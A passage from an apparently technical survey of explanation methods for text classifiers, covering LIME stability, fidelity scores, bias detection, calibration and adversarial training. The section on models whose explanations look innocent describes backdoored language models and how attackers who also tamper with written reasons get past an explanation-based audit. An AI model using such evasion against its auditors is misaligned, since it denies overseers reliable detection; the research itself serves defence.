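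### Explanations that change with small edits

LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction because it draws altered copies of the text at random. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) kept the text and classifier fixed, varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared each explanation with one from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% to 84% on two datasets of short texts and 71.5% on IMDB. Explanations of IMDB reviews varied considerably below about 4,000 copies. With 1,000 copies, LIME may therefore find a dominant shortcut but still rank the other words inconsistently, which matters for a check that adds up the importance of several words.

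Burger and colleagues then searched for small rewordings that would change the explanation without changing the predicted class or the most important words. In one patient's description of symptoms, they replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint" fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

For BERT, the table shows how many of LIME's top words remained after a rerun on the same text, after random replacements, and after replacements from the search.

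| Dataset | Top words compared | Same text | Random replacements | Replacements from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Gender bias | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

On IMDB, an average of 0.85 of LIME's top five words changed when it was rerun on unedited text, compared with 1.4 after the search. More than half of the instability therefore came from LIME itself. A verdict with a narrow margin, such as the 0.07 for the sports item in the previous section, could easily flip on a second run. A developer could run LIME twice and treat any verdict that changes as undecided, but that would double the computing time.

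Larger models may have more stable explanations. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 64,800 cases. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets, altered each text in 18 ways, and explained the predictions of six models by deleting one word at a time. They measured the flip rate, which is how often the most important word changed after an alteration.

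| Model | Parameters | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% |

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier. The other four are decoders, which generate text one token at a time and can classify by generating the name of a class. The flip rates were almost the same when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the predicted class did not change, so an encoder can predict the same class while the apparent reason for its prediction changes.

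The gap between encoders and decoders was largest for damaged text. Deleting random words changed the top word in 83% of cases for encoders and 20% for decoders. Replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, changed it in only 2% to 3% of cases for both types of model. That is surprisingly low for translation, which can change much of a text's wording.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of model type from that of size, since the smallest decoder is more than 50 times larger than either encoder. The gap could also come from how their method breaks ties, because it picks the leftmost word when several have equal importance. If a very confident model gives its label a probability of exactly 1 whichever word is missing, every word has an importance of 0 and the first word always ranks top. The model's explanations would look perfectly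 stable but contain no information. Raina and colleagues found that extreme confidence hides the effect of single words from attackers in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred, so the size of the decoders' advantage is uncertain.

They also point out that a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. An explanation that wrongly shows "coach" every time is perfectly stable. The extra stability takes about 64 times as much computation as BERT for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 636 times as much for the one with 70 billion.

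### Measuring faithfulness by hiding words

Planting shortcuts requires training new classifiers, so researchers often use a shortcut of their own. They hide the words that an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and see how soon the prediction changes. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined a score of this kind:

fidelity = 1 − average share of words hidden before the prediction changes

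If hiding two of ten words is enough, the text scores 0.8. If the prediction never changes, it scores 0.

The fidelity score can depend more on the classifier than on the explanation. On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classified almost equally well, but fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. Hiding words never changed RoBERTa's prediction on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were not toxic, and hiding words in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa was arguably right to keep its predictions the same.

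Average fidelity on only the comments whose prediction changed can also be calculated from the reported figures. Since all other comments score 0, it was about 0.118 / 0.14 = 84% for RoBERTa and 0.304 / 0.91 = 33% for BERT, which reverses the ranking. This shows how much the result depends on the comments whose prediction never changed. It doesn't show that RoBERTa's explanations were better, because the two averages cover different comments.

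A classifier's answers can be erratic when many words are hidden, because such texts are unlike anything in its training data. In one example, a classifier rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" as 99% positive. Hiding "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" reduced this to 72%, but hiding two more words raised it to 95%. Crothers and colleagues conclude that scores based on hiding words can compare explanation methods on one model but can't show which of two models is easier to interpret. Erratic answers could also distort the explanations themselves, because LIME and deletion both depend on the classifier's answers to incomplete texts.

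### Models whose explanations look innocent

Someone can also deliberately train a model so that its explanations look acceptable. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites three works from 2020 on this risk, including *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by Slack and colleagues. A model can learn to give sensitive features such as race or gender low importance in explanations while its predictions remain biased. A trust check based only on those explanations could pass the model.

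An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. The classifier then behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in a text, when it gives the label the attacker wants. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) describes an audit for language models that return a label with a short written reason. The audit measures how much of the reason's wording comes from the input, and sends the text to a person if the overlap is unusually low.

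Liu and Zou tested two models with 7 billion parameters, five datasets and four kinds of backdoor. Without the audit, at least 98.7% of texts with a trigger received the attacker's label. With it, fewer than 2% got through in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the audit flagged at most 3.7% of ordinary texts. The worst result was on AG News, where half of the texts with one kind of trigger got through on one model.

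These attackers had tampered only with the labels. When they also tampered with the written reasons, the audit's AUROC on AG News fell to 0.37–0.57, about as good as guessing or worse. At a false-positive rate of 10%, 69% to 92% of the attacks got through. A second audit, in which the model answers further questions about its evidence, reduced this to 46% to 63%. At a false-positive rate of 20%, 43% to 51% still got through. Liu and Zou consider this useful for choosing texts for human review but far too weak for automatic blocking. They note that the second audit relies on the compromised model to verify its own answers.

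The audit is based on written reasons, not word attributions, so these figures don't measure how easily someone could deceive TOKI. But TOKI similarly depends on the classifier it is testing, because LIME builds its explanation entirely from that classifier's outputs. This matters most to an organisation that buys a classifier or downloads one from strangers, because a developer who trained the model on trusted data has less reason to expect deception.

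### Explanations that do find biased predictions

Wang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal a classifier's bad reasons in practice. They studied hate-speech classifiers, including BERT and Qwen3, a decoder with 4 billion parameters. In each text that mentioned a race, gender or religion, they swapped the group for another and measured how much the probability of the predicted class changed. A large change means the prediction depended on the group. This measure is based on the classifier's behaviour, not on anyone's opinion of an explanation, so it avoids the weakness in TOKI's benchmark.

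They then compared the change with the importance that 14 variants of explanation methods gave to the group's name. The best variants were effective across models and kinds of bias. Deletion worked best for BERT, which is partly expected because removing a word and replacing it are similar tests. For Qwen3, methods based on gradient length worked best.

In one test on race, Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3's predictions in which the group's name had the largest gradient. Changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.1 points in the rest. Asking Qwen3 whether its own predictions relied on bias was a much worse check. It reported bias in 86 of 4,000 cases, and those predictions were less biased than the others.

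Most of the better methods also kept working on BERT models trained to give group names less importance, though explanations based on attention weights became much less useful. This is some reassurance about accidental concealment, but these models had not learned to deceive, and the study did not include LIME.

To choose between models, Wang and colleagues ranked them by the average importance of group names in each model's explanations, but no explanation method consistently matched a simpler ranking that used the replacement test on a few hundred validation texts. The explanations were even worse than a random ranking at identifying the fairest model. A likely reason is that training against bias also changes how a model distributes importance over words, so the same score can mean different things in two models.

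This fits the warning from Crothers and colleagues about comparing models, and it suggests caution with TOKI's flag rates too. If one spam filter has 8% of its predictions flagged and another has 12%, the first doesn't necessarily rely less on shortcuts. A developer who suspects that the filters rely on particular words can replace those words in a few hundred texts and measure how each filter's predictions change, without using explanations.

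## What the trust check finds that the other defences miss, and the reverse

Adversarial training, ensembles and uncertainty estimates don't compare the words behind a prediction with the meaning of the class, so a classifier can do well by all three while relying on words like "Posting". The trust check can also miss problems, mainly wrong predictions and correct ones that a small change of wording would overturn.

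### What each method needs and what it produces

The table lists typical requirements. Extra labels are labels a developer needs beyond the ordinary training labels, and extra passes are additional runs of the finished classifier for each text.

| Method | Retraining | Extra labels | Access to the model | Extra passes per text | When it acts | Output | Changes the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
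| Adversarial training | Yes | None | Full | None | Before use | A new classifier | Yes |
| Ensemble of separate models | Yes, several models | None | Full, for training | One per additional member | In use | A combined label and a measure of disagreement | Yes |
| Vote over altered copies | Usually | None | Full for retraining, then outputs only | 16 to 5,000, or more for some certificates | In use | A label, sometimes with a certificate | Yes |
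| Temperature scaling | No | Labels for held-out texts | Class scores or probabilities | None | In use | Adjusted confidence | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | None | Full | Often 10 to 50 | In use | Averaged probabilities and an uncertainty score | Occasionally |
| Detector that hides each word | Only of the detector | Examples of attacked text | Class scores | One per word | In use | An alarm | No |
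| Trust check with LIME | No | Labels for the texts it checks | Class probabilities | 5,000 | In testing | A pass or a flag, with a list of words | No |

Access to a classifier's weights and training texts matters most to organisations that rent the classifier. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that commercial services do not provide the model's weights. Their customers therefore cannot use gradient-based explanations, but they can use LIME. TOKI also needs the classifier's training texts, which customers seldom have, though labelled texts of the same kind might work instead.

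The trust check finds faults, but the developer has to fix them. A flagged prediction is already correct, so there is no label to change. Instead, the developer has to find out why the classifier relies on the flagged words, then remove those words or collect better data, and retrain, as Ribeiro and colleagues did by hand with the newsgroup classifier.

### A prediction that survives synonyms

Lam and colleagues argue that a prediction can be robust and still untrustworthy. Their example is a negative Amazon review that a BERT classifier labelled correctly with high confidence. According to LIME, the most important words were "back", "the", "anything" and "through", although the review also contained "too slow" and "give up".

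They attacked the review with a standard software library, and the label stayed the same. They then replaced ten of the words LIME had highlighted with synonyms, including "back" with "end" and "through" with "by". The classifier still predicted "negative", so the prediction would have passed a synonym-based robustness test.

Deleting some of the irrelevant words made the classifier switch to "positive", even though the complaints were still there. Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review made the classifier label it negative, although its meaning hadn't changed.

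The prediction was therefore robust only to substitution. A test that deletes words would have found this fault, so Lam and colleagues go too far in concluding that robustness testing could not have found it. Text-CRS and CERT-ED, for example, offer certificates against deletion. The ten replaced words included "slow" and "not", which are sensible evidence of a bad review, so some of the classifier's reasons were relevant.

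The trust check adds a short list of suspect words for a tester to try deleting or inserting first. Without that list, the tester has thousands of words to choose from.

A prediction can deserve a flag even when deleting a word doesn't change its label. Suppose a classifier adds each word's contribution to a starting lead of −1.0 for "sports". In one item, "coach" adds 2.0 and "Monday" adds 2.5, so "sports" leads by 3.5. It still leads by 1.0 without "Monday" and by 1.5 without "coach", so deleting either word leaves the label unchanged. The trust check flags the item because "Monday", which is unrelated to sports, contributes more than "coach". The same weight on "Monday" can cause an error in a business item. If "sports" trails there by 1.5, adding "Monday" gives it a lead of 1.0, and the classifier chooses the wrong label.

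Reliance on shortcuts and vulnerability to attack overlap. When Lam and colleagues used TOKI's findings to guide an attack, it succeeded more often than A2T on ten of eleven datasets and equally often on the other. Its success rate was 36% on Amazon reviews, compared with 19% for A2T, and 80% on IMDB, compared with 65%. The guided attack also exploited relevant words that the classifier gave too little weight, so the difference doesn't measure only the harm from shortcuts.

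### Confident for irrelevant reasons

Lam and colleagues also compared the human labels in their benchmark with the classifiers' confidence. Among predictions with at least 80% confidence, between 2% and 29% were untrustworthy, depending on the collection. Among less confident predictions, between 51% and 92% were trustworthy. Accepting every confident prediction and rejecting the rest would therefore let through some predictions based on bad reasoning and discard many sound ones.

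These ranges are wide partly because untrustworthy predictions were much more common in some collections than in others. Within a collection, confidence helps somewhat to distinguish trustworthy predictions from untrustworthy ones. On HateXplain, 64.5% of the trustworthy predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 39.5% of the untrustworthy ones. On the new set of 245, the shares were 92.5% and 89.5%, so confidence barely distinguished the two groups, though that set is small.

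This comparison also puts confidence at a slight disadvantage, because confidence is usually used to separate right predictions from wrong ones, and the benchmark contains only right ones.

Lam and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures in general are unsuitable for judging trustworthiness, but they tested only softmax confidence. Dropout, ensembles and Bayesian methods might do better or worse. Ensembles may not help much, because if "Posting" predicts atheism in the training data, every member trained on those data can learn the same shortcut, and the members will agree. Dropout could expose a shortcut that depends on only a few units, but the network may not store it that way. Dropout would be easy to test, because the benchmark's labels already exist and the method needs no retraining.

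### Wrong predictions and successful attacks

The trust check applies only to correct predictions, so it misses successful attacks, which make the classifier predict the wrong class. This doesn't matter during testing, because the labels already show which predictions are wrong.

Live systems have no labels to check predictions against, but Lam and colleagues still recommend TOKI for monitoring them and describe it as a practical safety net. The user then has to assume that the predicted class is right and check whether the important words fit it. Sometimes the words won't fit and the check will catch an error by luck, but a wrong prediction can also pass, like the lottery joke that a filter classified as spam.

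How useful the check would be as a safety net depends on the share of wrong predictions that pass it, which can't be calculated from the benchmark. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 live texts right, and 5% of those correct predictions rely on irrelevant words. At the rates from the new set, about 8,140 of the correct predictions pass. If half of the 1,000 wrong ones also pass, errors make up 5.8% of everything that passes, down from 10% before the check. If 90% of the wrong ones pass, the share stays at about 10%.

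Catch-all classes are another difficulty. Spam has a recognisable vocabulary, but legitimate mail can be about anything, so it is unclear which words a correct "not spam" prediction should rely on.

The trust check also doesn't measure how easily a correct prediction could change. If a classifier labels a review favourable because of the word "superb", the prediction passes, even if replacing "superb" with "fine" would flip the label. Only a robustness test would reveal that weakness. An ambiguous review can pass too, because its label can come from relevant words. An uncertainty estimate is better for detecting ambiguity.

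### Training for the same label and the same reasons

Some researchers have used explanations inside the other defences. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argue that a robust classifier should predict the same label for the same reasons when the wording changes. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a film review correctly before and after a synonym swap, but relies on "clever" the first time and "cinema" the second. Ordinary adversarial training would treat this as a success because both labels are correct.

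Their method, FLAT, gives every word in the vocabulary an importance φ between 0 and 1, which is the same in every text. During training the network sees each word with probability φ and a blank otherwise. In use, FLAT multiplies each word's embedding by φ. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction loss + γ · Σ |φ(original word) − φ(replacement)|

where the sum runs over the words that an attack replaced, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and "marvellous" has 0.3, the pair adds 0.6γ. Training brings the two values together, so that swapping one word for the other no longer hides the main evidence from the network. The prediction loss covers both original and altered texts. It also includes a term that keeps the importances from all drifting towards 1, where they would distinguish nothing.

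Chen and Ji attack the current model, train on the altered texts and repeat this three to five times. The table shows their results for BERT under TextFooler. The first number in each cell is accuracy under attack. The second is the share of the five most important words that the explanations of the original and altered texts have in common, counting synonyms as the same word. TREC is a set of short questions in six categories.

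| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 4.7% / 56% | 5.6% / 56% | 12.4% / 64% |
| IMDB | 3.8% / 33% | 23.3% / 25% | 28.4% / 38% |
| AG News | 11.8% / 48% | 30.7% / 40% | 32.3% / 53% |
| TREC | 37.6% / 87% | 40.0% / 89% | 55.0% / 90% |

On IMDB and AG News, ordinary adversarial training made the labels much more robust but the reasons for them less consistent. The test itself may account for part of the drop in consistency, because an attacker has to change more words to fool a stronger classifier. FLAT improved both robustness and consistency on all four datasets, and its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within 1.2 points of BERT's. The high overlap on TREC is weak evidence of consistency, since its questions average only ten words.

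On SST2, FLAT also beat adversarial training when models trained on TextFooler's examples faced six other attacks, by only 0.8 to 5.1 points with BERT but by 5 to 40 points with a CNN. With an LSTM, removing the penalty on differences in importance lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 10.0%. These tests don't include the temperature correction because they came before Raina and colleagues showed that extreme confidence can mislead an attack.

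FLAT makes a classifier's reasons consistent but not necessarily relevant to the class. Chen and Ji compare two explanations with each other and never with the class, so a classifier that gives "Posting" and "mailing" the same high importance incurs no penalty. FLAT's requirement that only a few words matter doesn't help either, because a good shortcut predicts the label well. A developer who trains with FLAT would still need a trust check.

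### Learning which explanations accompany mistakes

The trust check assumes in advance that important words should be related to the class. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, learn from examples what a healthy explanation looks like. They train a second model, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether the main model's answer is right:

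1. Explain each answer with LIME or with SHAP, a similar method based on Shapley values.
2. Sort the words by type, such as proper nouns in the question or verbs in the passage, and add up the importance of each type.
3. Train a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on these totals, using 500 labelled texts from the new source.

For example, a question-answering model's answer is more likely to be wrong if the model gives little weight to the names in the question. The calibrator's score replaces the model's own confidence.

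Ye and Durrett tested this on models applied to unfamiliar data. SQuAD-Adv consists of reading-comprehension questions with a misleading sentence added to each passage. TriviaQA and HotpotQA are other question sets. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the model was right.

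| New data | Confidence alone | Calibrator without explanations | Calibrator with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| QNLI | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MRPC | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

Explanations helped most on the attacked questions. When the model answered only the highest-scoring quarter of SQuAD-Adv questions, its average F1 was 92.3 with the LIME calibrator and 72.4 with plain confidence. On the other four sets, the explanations themselves added only 0.8 to 1.8 points, and most of the improvement came from simpler features.

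A calibrator trained on the attacked questions did not transfer to HotpotQA. It ranked answers there worse than plain confidence did, presumably because it had learned the signs of one attack. Calibrators did transfer between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the difficulties are more natural.

Ye and Durrett point out that generating the explanations takes a lot of computing. For a developer who has the model's weights, fine-tuning the original model is usually a better use of 500 labelled texts. It gave better results on four of the five sets, all but TriviaQA.

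Unlike the trust check, this method covers wrong predictions, and it could run on live text once the calibrator is trained. But it wouldn't reliably expose a shortcut, because if the shortcut still works on the labelled texts, the calibrator learns to treat reliance on it as a sign of a correct answer. Adding up importance by word type also hides which words were responsible. *CATfOOD* (2023) criticises this and gives the calibrator information about the meaning of the important words, which makes the method somewhat more like a trust check.

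### Lowering confidence when no word stands out

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, use attributions during training to adjust confidence itself. (This Li did not lead the comparison of eleven defences described earlier.) They reason that if no word points strongly to any class, the classifier shouldn't be sure of its answer. Their method, CME, compares pairs of training texts in which the classifier gets text i wrong and text j right, and adds a penalty for each pair:

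max(0, tᵢ − tⱼ)², where t = ‖a‖ × confidence

Here a is the list of word attributions, which CME calculates from attention weights and their gradients, and ‖a‖ is its norm. Suppose the misclassified text has ‖a‖ = 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, so t is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while the correctly classified text has 0.5 and 0.8, so t is 0.40. The penalty is (0.54 − 0.40)², or about 0.02. Training can reduce it by making the classifier less confident about the misclassified text or less dependent on a few of its words. After training, the classifier needs no extra passes.

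The table shows BERT's calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, where lower is better. SNLI and QQP come from the same sources as the training data. MNLI and TPPDB, respectively, test the same tasks on unfamiliar data. HellaSWAG, also unfamiliar data, tests whether the model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Dataset | BERT | CME | BERT, temperature scaled | CME, temperature scaled |
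|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| QQP | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| MNLI | 7.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| TPPDB | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 2.1 |

On familiar data, temperature scaling alone did about as well as CME alone, or better. CME's gains on TPPDB and HellaSWAG were small until temperature scaling was added. Without temperature scaling, an earlier method by Park and Caragea did clearly better than CME on both datasets (5.7 and 5.5).

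The figures in the last column look impressive, but temperature scaling oddly removed most of CME's calibration error on HellaSWAG while barely changing plain BERT's, although the two started at similar levels. Li and colleagues took BERT's accuracy figures from an earlier paper. If its calibration figures came from there too, the two models' temperatures may have been fitted differently.

CME can't replace a trust check, because it might not lower the model's confidence when a prediction rests on a shortcut. A correct prediction that rests on the word "Posting" has a strong attribution and high confidence, which is the combination CME's penalty encourages for correct predictions.

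*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified phrases in the written reasoning of nine large language models that influenced the models' confidence. Telling the models to avoid these phrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy, so some of their confidence had depended on wording alone. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) instead examines how calibration affects explanations that rely on altered inputs.

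### An order of work for testing

No experiment described here compares different orders in which to apply these methods, but their strengths and weaknesses suggest one:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled texts from a different source. This needs no explanations, and it would have exposed the newsgroup classifier at once.
2. Run the trust check on a few hundred correct predictions and count which unrelated words keep appearing in the flags.
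3. Delete those words from some texts and insert them into others. If the labels change, the shortcut is real. If they don't, the flag may be a false alarm or the explanation unfaithful.
4. Repair the data and retrain.
5. Apply adversarial training if the classifier will face attackers, and test it against attacks that it didn't train on.
6. Repeat the trust check, then fit the temperature and choose the threshold for abstaining.

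Fixing shortcuts comes before adversarial training because that training can leave them in place or even strengthen them. A second trust check is needed after adversarial training because the training can change what the classifier bases its predictions on, as Chen and Ji's results suggest. Calibration comes last because every round of retraining changes the classifier's confidence scores.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives a more general reason for repeating tests: improving one property of a model often harms another. For example, adversarial training can widen the differences in accuracy between classes, so a developer should measure accuracy for each class again afterwards. The developer should also measure again how well confidence ranks mistakes, given what Sournac and colleagues found with images.

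### An order of work for live text

The order of the checks depends mostly on their speed. Confidence is available for every text without extra computation, so it can be checked first and doubtful cases sent to a person. A distance-based detector needs only one pass, so it can also run on every text. Detectors that hide words one at a time need a pass for each word, so they are better suited to texts that already look suspicious or could do serious harm. High confidence alone shouldn't exempt a text from the detector, because far-boundary attacks produce confident errors.

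An operator with several scores may want to merge them into one queue for reviewers. Detavernier and De Bock did this for uncertainty and robustness by averaging each prediction's position in the two rankings:

position = γ × position by uncertainty + (1 − γ) × position by robustness

With γ = 0.5, a text ranked 20th by uncertainty and 200th by robustness has an average rank of 110, so it comes after a text ranked 80th and 60th, whose average is 70. Averaging the ranks makes sense when both scores estimate the chance of an error. It would work badly for the trust check, because a confident prediction made for irrelevant reasons would end up low in the queue. It is better to draw a separate sample for the trust check.

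The trust check fits best into a regular audit of labelled texts. The mail server in the earlier examples could set aside 200 correctly classified spam messages a day. Explaining them would take one laptop about five and a half hours, at 100 seconds each. A sound filter would produce about 12 flags a day at the flag rates calculated earlier, so a large rise would stand out within a day or two.

These messages should be a random sample of the spam the filter receives. Reviewers also label doubtful cases, but auditing only those would miss the shortcuts that make the filter most confident.
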